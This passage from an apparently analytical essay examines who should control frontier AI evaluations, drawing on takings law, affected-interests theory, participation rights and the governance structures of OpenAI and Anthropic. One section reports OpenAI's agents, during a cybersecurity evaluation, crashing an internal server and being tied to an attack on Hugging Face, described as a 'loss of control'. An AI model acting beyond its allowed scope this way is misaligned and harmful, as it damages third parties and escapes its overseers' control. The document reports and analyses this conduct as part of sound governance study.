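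A law that sent METR's staff into OpenAI's offices for 120 days a year would look rather similar. But the Court said that a government may make entry a condition of a licence, permit or registration if the condition has a real connection with the risk and is in proportion to it, so it expected most health and safety inspections to survive. A law that licensed frontier developers and sent state inspectors to check them would probably survive a legal challenge too. Private evaluators could enter under the same condition if the law gave them a defined inspection to carry out. Letting in any qualified researcher would be legally riskier, because it would look more like the organisers' right to enter.

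*Cedar Point* applies less clearly to an evaluator who queries a model remotely, because the case was about people walking onto land. A court might well treat remote access as an ordinary regulation of business, which requires compensation much less often.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the leading case on secrets, concerned health and safety data that Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. Monsanto objected when Congress allowed the agency to use the data in assessing rivals' products and to disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but held that whether the government had taken them depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted them. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for such secrets, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. After 1978 companies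 had notice of what the agency might do with their data. Monsanto still submitted data in order to sell pesticides, so it had no claim to compensation for those later submissions.

If officials promised OpenAI in 2027 to keep its training methods secret and then published them in 2029, the government would probably have to compensate the company. The same reasoning applies to disclosure by private evaluators, since a secret loses its value no matter who reveals it. This suggests that an AI law should say from the start what information regulators may publish and who else may see it.

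A developer might reply that permission to sell its own product is not a benefit granted by the government. Raisin growers won with a similar argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the Court distinguished *Monsanto* partly because pesticides are dangerous and raisins are not. Much may therefore depend on whether judges consider frontier models dangerous.

*New York v. Burger* (1987) is about searches, not takings. Police officers inspected a junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant, as a state law allowed, and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the owner of a business in a "closely regulated" industry can expect less privacy. A law allowing such inspections must serve a substantial public interest, the lack of a warrant must be necessary to make the law work, and the law must limit when inspectors may come and what they may look at.

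AI developers probably do not belong to a closely regulated industry yet. In 2015 the Court counted only four such industries (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels. State inspectors might therefore need a warrant or a procedure that lets the developer take its objections to a neutral official first. Evaluators sent by the state would probably face the same limits, because they would be acting on its behalf. These limits seem a minor obstacle for a test that takes 20 working days, but they could matter more if inspectors suspected that someone was about to delete the records of an incident.

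### Capture and offensive uses

A regulator may come to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call capture. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) states that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California. Their taxes and jobs give the state a reason to be lenient with them. Fox Business notes that Newsom's office has also advertised a partnership with Anthropic that gives state agencies Claude at half price. None of this shows that the state has been lenient, and its November recommendations were strict. But a future governor with a budget deficit might be more reluctant to shut down a large taxpayer's best product.

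Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that private auditors, too, are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The November report suggests that officials, rather than developers, might choose who evaluates which company. It also proposes funding public computing with a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors. That may be a poor choice of tax, since it would make longer, more careful evaluations more expensive.

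Governments can also be too harsh, or harsh to the wrong company. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the June order could let the government use its influence over early access against companies it was in conflict with. His worry has some basis. Shortly before Mythos Preview came out, the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued. A veto would be harder to abuse if the government had to give reasons and companies could challenge it in court. Under the EU's rules, a developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the documents they mention.

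A more awkward problem is that states want to use dangerous capabilities themselves. The NSA both spies on foreign networks and helps defend American ones, and the June order lets its director decide which models need special treatment. A model that can find unknown software flaws threatens hospitals and banks, but it is also very useful to a spy agency. The NSA might prefer to keep quiet about what a model can do, or to approve a release on terms that left the agency with the best version. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if this had happened, because the tests are classified.

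There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this. A civilian body such as CAISI would have less of a conflict, but it may know less about real attacks. As a compromise, intelligence agencies could advise on the design of the tests while a civilian body runs them and reports the results to legislators.

### Governments without a developer

A British or Brazilian voter may be as exposed to an AI-assisted cyberattack as an American one, but all three leading developers are American companies. The US government can therefore influence which other governments see those companies' models.

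The record for Anthropic's Mythos models is incomplete but fairly informative. In June 2026 the export-control letter cut off access for every foreign person, and the exemption two weeks later covered a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. In September Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had judged them secure. According to a later Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, Anthropic did not share the latest version of Mythos with the British institute and gave no explanation. The wording suggests that the institute had received an earlier version, presumably Mythos Preview. The European Commission has a legal right to request access to a model, but its known requests up to October were for information, which would not have given it access to any version of Mythos.

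Rozen reported on October 11th, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, that Washington had relented and American developers could again give Britain's institute early access. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change and was confident it would last, but he also said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

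The EU has more bargaining power, because a developer that defies the Commission could lose a very large market. This protects Europeans from a model sold in Europe, but does much less against one that a developer uses only in California, or against an attacker who uses a model that the EU has banned. Virkkunen's answer is for Europe to build its own models as quickly as possible so that it does not depend on American or Chinese ones, but few countries could afford to do the same.

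A country with neither a leading developer nor a large market has to rely on what others publish. An international authority like Hinton's could share its findings with such a country and perhaps give it a vote on what to test. But the countries where the developers are based would have to agree to give the authority access, and in September 2026 the United States was unwilling to show new models even to one of its closest allies.

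## The view that the people affected should have a say

A hospital patient in Brazil cannot vote in American elections and may never have used an American AI model, but someone could still use one to attack her hospital's computers. Many political theorists think that people like her should have some say in decisions that put them at risk. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this idea to AI, which already influences who gets a loan or a university place. It argues that citizens must be able to deliberate on the aims of such systems and on how people can get redress.

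### The argument from affected interests

*The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) connects the idea with a maxim of Roman law, that what touches everyone must have everyone's approval. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form in *After the Revolution?* (1970), where he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. He also used the principle to exclude people, arguing that someone whose interests a decision does not significantly affect has no good claim to help make it.

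The two main reasons to accept the principle are that decision-makers may disregard the interests of people who cannot influence them, and that having some control over what happens to you is part of running your own life. Both reasons apply whether a government or a company makes the decision, so Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, extends the principle to private corporations. In his version, a person should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions regularly or deeply affect her important interests.

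Fung doubts that states can still protect their citizens by regulating companies, even when citizens control the state, because so many decisions now come from abroad or from private firms. He admits that his argument depends on states being unable to do this. That is fairly plausible for AI, since even the EU has little power over a model that a developer uses only in California.

Critics object that affecting people is often not wrong. A baker who opens a better shop may ruin the one across the road, but few people would give its owner a vote on the opening. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that defenders of global democracy have not explained well enough how they think a decision wrongs a person by affecting her.

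### Who counts as affected

It is also hard to know in advance who should take part, because who is affected can depend on what is decided. Suppose Heron's maker is deciding whether to sell the model to ambulance services in Lisbon or in Porto. If it chooses Lisbon, the decision mostly affects people there, so they should have had a say. But if they had taken part, they might have sent Heron to Porto, and then people in Porto should have had a say instead.

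Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, concluded in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that a principle that gives a say only to those actually affected by a decision is incoherent. He preferred a version that includes everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect, and he restated it in *Democratically Binding* (2011). Under this version, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

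Goodin does not worry about including too many people, because if people vote purely in their own interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. He worries more about future generations, who have interests but cannot vote. Guardians might represent them, as guardians already represent young heirs.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's version of the principle is the only coherent one, but argues that this version cannot draw boundaries between groups of decision-makers, which was the principle's original purpose. A worldwide vote on whether SecureBio should get a fifth day with Astra would also be absurd.

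Fung thinks Goodin gives up too quickly. He imagines two neighbouring towns that each govern themselves without harming the other. If one begins to build power plants whose fumes drift across the boundary, the other town's residents gain a claim to influence its decisions, and lose it if the fumes stop. Nobody has to draw up a permanent list of voters. One person can belong to many groups of affected people, and her influence may be indirect, for example through a delegate.

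Fung's approach works well for harms that build up or repeat. If Heron ranks callers with strong accents too low, they can complain and gain influence over the next version. But it is less helpful against a model that might cause one enormous disaster, because people would gain influence only after the disaster. For such risks, Goodin's attention to people a decision might affect seems better, even if a worldwide vote is not.

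Another question is whether everyone affected should have an equal say. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* describes a rival view, that people should have influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Imagine a city of a million people voting on whether to delay Heron for a month to test it on more accents. The delay would lower the welfare of 950,000 residents by one unit each and raise that of the other 50,000, who have strong accents, by 30 units each. If everyone votes in their own interest, 95 percent vote against the delay, but if votes are weighted by stakes, it wins by 1.5 million to 950,000. The weighted vote gives the better result for the city as a whole, but someone would have to measure the stakes, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their own.

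### Does a company govern people?

Another argument for giving people a say compares a company to a state. In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish disobedience. Employers can do this, and sometimes punish workers for what they say or do in their free time. She calls such a government private when the people under it have no standing to hold it to account. *In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (2016), by Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras, considers six objections to the comparison and concludes that firms, too, should be run democratically.

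The best-known objection to comparing firms with states is that workers choose their employer and can leave. Nobody chooses where to be born, and emigrating is usually much harder than changing jobs. States can also use physical force, which goes beyond a firm's strongest sanction of dismissal. Defenders of the comparison reply that a worker who leaves one boss usually has to find another with similar powers. This seems especially true of researchers who want to work on the most capable models, since only a few companies have them.

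A customer can leave a developer by cancelling a subscription, which is easier than leaving a state. The objection about leaving does not apply to the Brazilian patient, because she never dealt with the developer and has nothing to cancel. Most of the comparison with a state also fails in her case, because the developer gives her no orders and cannot punish her. It may endanger her, but that does not mean it governs her, just as a factory that pollutes a river does not govern the people downstream.

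Someone who calls an ambulance is in an intermediate position. Heron determines how long she waits, and she cannot ask for a different model. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) raises concerns about private actors who exercise this sort of public authority without authorisation, and recommends giving people an accessible way to challenge decisions, an impartial review and a remedy. If a public ambulance service chose Heron, the caller can also complain to the officials who run the service. Neither route would help a stranger if someone used Heron to attack their hospital.

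### Nozick's suitors and orchestra

Robert Nozick rejected any general right to a say over what affects you. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. He also argues that an orchestra's musicians had no right to a say in whether their conductor, Arturo Toscanini, retired, even though they would have lost much of their income if he had.

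A third example is closer to what AI companies do. You lend some people your bus for a year, and they arrange their lives around it. When you return and ask for it back, they claim a say in the decision because it affects them so much. Nozick thinks this claim has no merit, since the bus is yours and they were better off for having used it. By this reasoning, a small firm that built its business on an old OpenAI model would have no right to a say in whether OpenAI retired it. Nozick allows that an owner should perhaps take others into account, so OpenAI might still be wrong to ignore the firm's interests.

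Fung replies to the story of the suitors that his principle covers organisations, not individuals making intimate decisions. That answers the marriage example and probably the one about Toscanini's retirement. But if a company had lent out the bus, Nozick would still give the passengers no say, while Fung might give them some influence if they depended on the bus enough. Nozick and Fung disagree about whether owning something settles who may decide what happens to it.

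Nozick's examples are persuasive partly because nobody in them is in danger. The suitors, musicians and passengers lose, at worst, a benefit they had no right to keep. Nozick explicitly sets aside decisions that violate someone's rights, such as cutting off her arm. What he would grant the Brazilian patient therefore depends on whether exposing a person to a risk can violate her rights.

### What people at risk may claim

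Nozick discusses this question earlier in the same book. He considers three ways to treat an action that might injure others or damage their property:

1. forbid it and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm results;
2. allow it, provided that the person who does it compensates those actually harmed;
3. allow it, provided that he compensates everyone whom he exposed to the risk.

Suppose that releasing a model gives each of a million people a one in 10,000 chance of losing $20,000 in a cyberattack. We would expect about 100 victims and total losses of $2 million. Under the second rule, the developer pays each victim $20,000. Under the third, it pays each of the million people $2, which also comes to $2 million, plus the expense of sending out a million payments. Nozick thinks such expenses can make the fairest rule impractical.

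Compensation is not always enough. Money cannot compensate a dead person, and a developer might not have enough to pay for a very large disaster. Nozick also argues that people would still fear some acts even if they were sure of full compensation, and that this general fear is a reason to forbid such acts. Usually one ought to get a person's consent before crossing their boundaries, but a developer cannot negotiate with victims nobody can identify in advance.

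Under Nozick's principle, people who forbid a risky activity must sometimes compensate the person they stop. If a society bans someone with epilepsy from driving, the people who become safer should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, because driving is an ordinary part of life. But neighbours who stop a manufacturer from using an unusually dangerous process owe him nothing if he has other profitable ones. A frontier developer looks more like the manufacturer. If the law kept an untested model off the market, the developer could still sell its tested models, so the principle would probably not require anyone to compensate it.

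The developer could reply that it is only selling software, which thousands of companies do. Nozick admits that his principle depends heavily on how we describe an action, since even an unusually dangerous process can be described as a way of earning a living. He also has no rule for how much risk is too much. He can't set a limit on the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, because he believes that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so any limit above a penny would be too high. Nor can he forbid every risk, because that would make ordinary life impossible.

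The legal scholar Charles Fried, whom Nozick discusses, suggested that people would accept normal risks from one another in exchange for the freedom to impose similar risks themselves. This makes sense for driving but is harder to apply to frontier AI, because the patient cannot train a model that puts the AI developer's staff at similar risk. She may still benefit if AI leads to cheaper medicines, but that is a different exchange, and nobody asked her to agree to it.

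Even by Nozick's standards, then, someone whom a model endangers may have a claim to compensation, or to have others stop the developer, but she does not automatically get a vote. Her claim would be of little use if she could not find out about the danger, which is a good argument for telling her what the evaluators found. There is no obvious line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, so someone has to draw one. Locke thought people were bad judges in their own cases, which counts against leaving the decision either to the developer or to frightened people who would gain nothing from a release.

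This argument is much weaker for a worker who loses her job because a model does it more cheaply. Nozick would compare her to the musicians, while Fung would probably say that the developer deeply affects her important interests. Anyone who wants to give her a say over evaluations has to argue from her affected interests rather than from danger.

### From knowing the findings to refusing a release

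A say over evaluations could mean any of at least five rights, and the arguments above support some of these more strongly than others. The table applies the rights to people who might call an ambulance.

| Right | What it would mean for Heron | What the developer would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| To know the findings | Callers can read how often Heron ranks strong accents too low | Publication of the relevant results |
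| To propose tests | A patients' group asks for a test on people who stammer | A duty to have each proposal considered and answered |
| To be consulted | A panel of callers comments on the test plan before testing starts | A duty to listen, but not to agree |
| To choose evaluators | The panel picks a nonprofit from a list of qualified ones | Loss of control over who does the test |
| To refuse release | The panel can stop Heron from going on sale | A veto |

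A right to know has the most support because it follows both from having one's interests affected and from being put in danger. It also imposes little on the developer. Some findings would help attackers, such as the exact steps a model gave for making a virus. People could still learn which tests the evaluators ran and how serious they considered the risk, without learning those steps.

Giving affected people a right to propose tests would also improve the quality of evaluations. Callers with strong accents, for example, know which words dispatchers tend to mishear. The evaluator could not run every proposed test, but it could be required to give written reasons for rejecting one. Otherwise, a developer could collect proposals and ignore them.

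People can also be consulted and then ignored. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked eight degrees of public involvement and classed both informing and consulting people as tokenism, because neither guarantees that anyone will act on their views. This seems a little harsh on informing people, since callers who know that Heron fails them can go to a court, a regulator or a newspaper, while attending a meeting may give them nothing they can use.

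Giving the people affected a right to choose evaluators would address the complaint that a company chooses who evaluates it. Most people cannot tell a good evaluator from a bad one, but they would not need to if an accreditor had already removed the incompetent ones. They might also choose differently from a government. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts to handle AI safeguards more than they trusted the federal government or the industry.

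A right to refuse release is the hardest to justify, and it matters a great deal whether individuals or a group would hold it. If each of 100 people had a veto over release and a 1 percent chance of using it, the chance that nobody would use it is only about 37 percent. With 1,000 people, that chance falls to about one in 23,000. Anyone with a veto could also demand something unrelated in return for not using it, as Infirm did with Able. A panel that decides by majority vote would avoid most of these problems, but it could outvote the few people most at risk.

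Institutions that buy AI can already refuse it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that no single organisation controls frontier AI from the model to its final use, and recommends that hospitals, banks, courts and other deployers keep a record of every decision that involves such a system. An ambulance service could refuse to buy Heron until it had seen a test on local accents, and callers might find it easier to influence the service than the developer. But an institution can only refuse a model that someone wants to sell it, so this gives no protection from internal deployment.

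### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have run several experiments in public input, including an early one in 2023 by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic used the results to write a "constitution", the list of principles from which a model learns how to behave. It then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The first did as well as the second or better, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which takes this as a sign that alignment could be more democratic. In 2024 Anthropic added only one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

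OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a larger international exercise that year. The company surveyed over 1,000 people about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that participants were originally from more than 50 countries and agreed with the Spec about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals. It adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility, according to Longterm Wiki. One of the changes concerned political content.

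These people were consulted, in the sense used in the table. OpenAI wrote the questions and decided which answers to accept. The high level of agreement is mildly reassuring about the Spec, but 1,000 people are a tiny sample of the people the models affect. A person can also agree with every rule in a document without agreeing that its author should make the final decisions. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's current constitution. It praises the document for being open about the company's intentions, but argues that openness is not democratic authorisation.

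Both companies asked how a model should behave, but not which dangers to test for, who should do the testing, what to publish or whether to release the model. The answers could still influence evaluations indirectly, because a behaviour test needs a standard of good behaviour. For example, if the public helped write a rule against flattering users, an evaluator could test whether the model followed it.

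Asking the public about unreleased models would be harder, since the relevant facts are often secret and technical. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tests a possible solution, in which AI agents deliberate on behalf of individuals. A caller's agent might read the full report on Heron and argue for what she wants without showing her the trade secrets in it.

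The main study involved 746 people. They preferred the agents to a simpler process in which they gave their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have participated directly. The agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the simpler process and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness.

The agents reliably moved policies towards what their users wanted. But an agent had more influence if its user told it to talk more or cooperate less, so people who were good at writing instructions could gain an unfair advantage. Prabhu recommends exploring their use cautiously and sees the agents as a way to amplify human input rather than replace it. If agents were used in evaluations, a caller whose agent ran on a model from Heron's own developer would also be relying on that company to represent her interests against its own.

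Ordinary people could also learn enough to decide for themselves. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by developers, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would evaluate models trained on each constitution but would not choose between them. A developer could ignore the council's choices, but would then lose access to federal contracts that required one of the three constitutions.

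A council like this could choose evaluators instead. It might pick three from an accredited list every two years, and a developer that wanted federal contracts would have to give one of them access. Three months of training seems more than enough for members to compare evaluators' records, methods and funding. The Brazilian patient would still have no seat on the council, and a developer that did not need federal contracts could keep choosing its own evaluators.

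## Which participation rights already bind private owners

Frazier's council of randomly chosen Americans would be new, but the law already lets many people take part in decisions about property that belongs to someone else. A large German car maker must give its workers seats on its board, and a drug company cannot test a medicine on someone who refuses it. Some people with such rights can only demand information or a hearing, while others can appoint some of the decision-makers or say no. How much power these rights give also depends on who settles disagreements, because an owner who can wait for the other side to give up keeps most of its control.

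### Workers in the boardroom

Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the managers, can dismiss them and must approve certain major decisions. Under the Codetermination Act (1976), employees elect half the supervisory board in most companies with more than 2,000 workers in Germany.

The two halves are not quite equal. If a vote is tied, the board votes again, and if that vote is also tied, the chair gets a second vote. Electing a chair takes a two-thirds majority, but if no candidate reaches it, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair alone. Shareholders therefore win any dispute in which they stay united. An older law, passed in 1951 for coal and steel companies, adds a neutral board member instead of giving the chair a second vote. Representatives of both sides have to support that member.

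Employers argued that Germany's 1976 Codetermination Act violated their property rights. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act in 1979, partly because shareholders kept the final say, and left open whether it would have accepted a law giving employees and shareholders fully equal power.

Employees in a German workplace with at least five staff can also elect a works council. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers a lot of ordinary office software. If the employer and the council cannot agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The chair votes only if the other members cannot reach a majority, and the board's decision takes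 the place of an agreement.

Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an employer's use of AI has also been entitled to an outside expert, normally at the employer's expense. But its right to refuse is narrow. In 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT at work. The staff used private accounts that the employer could not see, so the employer was not monitoring them.

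### Neighbours of a factory and peoples on their land

The Aarhus Convention (1998), which binds the EU and most European countries, covers permits for installations such as refineries, waste plants and large power stations, many of them privately owned. The authority that issues the permit must tell the people likely to be affected about the project while all options are still open. It must let them comment, take due account of what they write, and publish its decision with reasons. They can go to court if it skips these steps. Environmental organisations can take part without proving that the plant would harm them. An authority that has followed the procedure may still approve a plant that every neighbour opposes.

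The convention also lets an authority withhold confidential commercial information, but the authority must disclose information about emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. A similar rule for AI might let a developer redact its training methods, but not the finding that its model could help someone make a virus.

Indigenous peoples have a stronger formal claim. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on states to consult them in good faith to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. The declaration is not a treaty, and governments and lawyers disagree about whether it lets a community refuse or only requires the state to seek agreement. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required actual consent for large projects with a major impact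 on a people's territory.

The Supreme Court of Canada recognised a more limited right in *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004). The province had let the forestry company Weyerhaeuser take over a licence to cut trees on islands that the Haida claimed. The court held that the province had to consult the Haida even though they had not yet proved their claim, and that this duty grew with the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. The Haida had no veto while their claim was unproven, and the company itself had no duty to consult them. If consultation fails, the government decides, and a court can review whether it consulted properly.

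*Haida* is relevant to AI because the duty to consult applied before the Haida had proved their claim. The Brazilian patient cannot prove that a model will harm her, but a rule like the Canadian one could still require someone to consult people like her, and to consult them more fully if the possible harm is very large.

### Research on people

People who take part in medical research have the clearest right to refuse. In American drug trials, researchers usually need each participant's informed consent, even if a private company owns the drug and pays for the trial, and participants can leave whenever they like. Giving everyone this veto doesn't create a deadlock or halt research, because each refusal applies only to the person who refuses. If 50 out of 1,000 people decline, the company can recruit 50 others.

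Consenting to research does not make a person an owner of the results. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor used cells from John Moore's spleen to develop a valuable cell line. The Supreme Court of California held that Moore did not own the cells after the operation, but could sue the doctor for failing to disclose his research and financial interests. Moore had a right to make an informed decision about who got access to his body, but no right to appropriate the cell line.

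American rules allow some trials of emergency treatments on unconscious patients, who cannot consent, if their lives are in danger and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Researchers must first consult representatives of the communities the patients will come from and publish the plans and risks. They must also publish the results afterwards. An ethics board, not the community, makes the final decision. Heron presents a similar problem, since nobody knows in advance who will call an ambulance.

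### Visitors to a farm

*State v. Shack* (1971) began on a New Jersey farm whose owner, Tedesco, housed his migrant workers on his land. Two men from publicly funded organisations, a field worker named Tejeras and a lawyer named Shack, came to see them. Tejeras wanted to remove an injured worker's stitches, and Shack wanted to advise another worker. Tedesco offered to fetch the workers but insisted that the legal consultation happen in his office and in his presence. The visitors refused and would not leave, so he called the police, and a local court convicted both men of trespass.

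The Supreme Court of New Jersey overturned the convictions. It held that owning land does not include a right to cut off the people who live there from the services available to them. Tedesco, the farmer, could ask visitors to identify themselves and state their general purpose, and could keep out pedlars if the workers had other ways to buy what they needed. But he could not deny the workers their privacy. The court did not require him to give up any control over what he grew or whom he hired.

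Tedesco's offer to sit in on the conversation resembles the suggestion that AI companies' employees should watch embedded evaluators. OpenAI has also kept some control over how evaluators use conversations with its staff. According to thezvi, Apollo Research may publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused. An evaluator could not simply rely on *Shack*, however, because Tedesco's workers lived on his farm, whereas OpenAI's engineers go home in the evening and can talk to anyone there, subject to their duties of confidentiality. *Cedar Point* differs from *Shack* in the same way, since the workers the union organisers wanted to reach did not live on the farm.

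### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it reorganised its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that Delaware would not object. California had investigated for about a year and a half and secured concessions, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets them out.

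- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
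- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receives its information.
- The company must give the foundation the staff, models and other resources that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

The committee could already delay a release before the restructuring, as OpenAI (2025) explained that February, but its authority came from a resolution of OpenAI's own board. Now the foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing that authority, and either party can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. In Hohfeld's terms, California has gained a claim. Members of the public are not parties to the agreement, so if they think OpenAI has broken its commitments, they can only complain to the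 attorney general.

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that it is unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a company this way, and that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

The memorandum never mentions evaluations by name, but the committee oversees safety processes and practices "with respect to model development and deployment", which surely include safety evaluations. It is less clear whether the committee could halt a test or a training run as well as a release. That may depend on a contract between the foundation and the company that OpenAI has not published.

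### The complaint that OpenAI is not keeping its promises

In September 2026, the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed each of the promises. It judged OpenAI compliant or presumably compliant with most of them and "potentially noncompliant" with three: putting the mission first in safety decisions, giving the foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. It did not claim to have proved any breach.

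The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, had caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and had met no pushback. This suggests that the committee has some power, though it is hard to judge how much without knowing which models it delayed and for how long.

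The coalition's most serious doubts concern the attack on Hugging Face in July. On 27 June, people at OpenAI connected suspicious activity by its agents with a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, a few days before the attack. It is not publicly known whether the committee had any part in these decisions about whether to stop a safety evaluation. If its part-time members heard nothing until afterwards, their right to halt a release was of no use, because the damage came from a test.

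The coalition also found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee supervise the company. The memorandum obliges the company to supply what the foundation reasonably needs, which helps OpenAI's critics less than it might seem to. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, goes a little too far in reading the memorandum as requiring the foundation to staff the committee properly. If the committee has no staff, the foundation may never have asked for any.

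Another complaint directly concerns outside evaluators. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, provides for work with third parties on evaluations. The Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Breaking this second framework can bring penalties under California's law, so the weaker promise has the clearer legal sanction.

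OpenAI has defended the arrangement on several of these points, though mostly on other occasions. It says in *Our structure* that it also put nearly all the foundation's directors on the company's board "to avoid fragmented governance". Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the foundation makes grants. OpenAI has also assigned the committee to oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. When a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had completed the company's "full testing and governance process". OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for whether a model can work autonomously for long periods, the ability at issue.

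OpenAI has closed one gap since the coalition wrote. It had promised that a second foundation director would stay off the company's board, and in September it appointed Paul Christiano to that role. Christiano, who will also join the safety committee, has evaluated frontier models for the US government and founded a nonprofit that does alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation says he will remain a government adviser but recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so CAISI will lose his help with evaluating any company's models.

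Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board as well. This overlap matters most if the company ignores the committee. The foundation could then replace the company's directors, but nine of the people voting would be deciding whether to replace themselves. German law keeps managers off the supervisory board, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sits on the board that is supposed to supervise his company.

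Outsiders have tried to stop some of OpenAI's tests. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that its inability to control its products might pose "an imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm". According to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), they demanded that the company stop all tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. A letter cannot compel a company to stop, but Alabama followed it with a subpoena for documents. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

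### Anthropic's trust and the employees' letter

Anthropic has given some power to an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trust has five members with no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing part of the board, eventually a majority, and they choose their own successors. Anthropic must notify them before certain actions that could significantly change the company, but does not need their consent. A nearly unanimous supermajority of the other shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement.

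The trustees can elect directors who would order a test or stop a release, but they cannot do either themselves. Electing directors is a slow way to influence any one evaluation, but it could have a large effect over several years. Nobody outside the trust can vote on who the trustees are. Christiano was one of the first trustees. He later worked for the government and then joined OpenAI's foundation.

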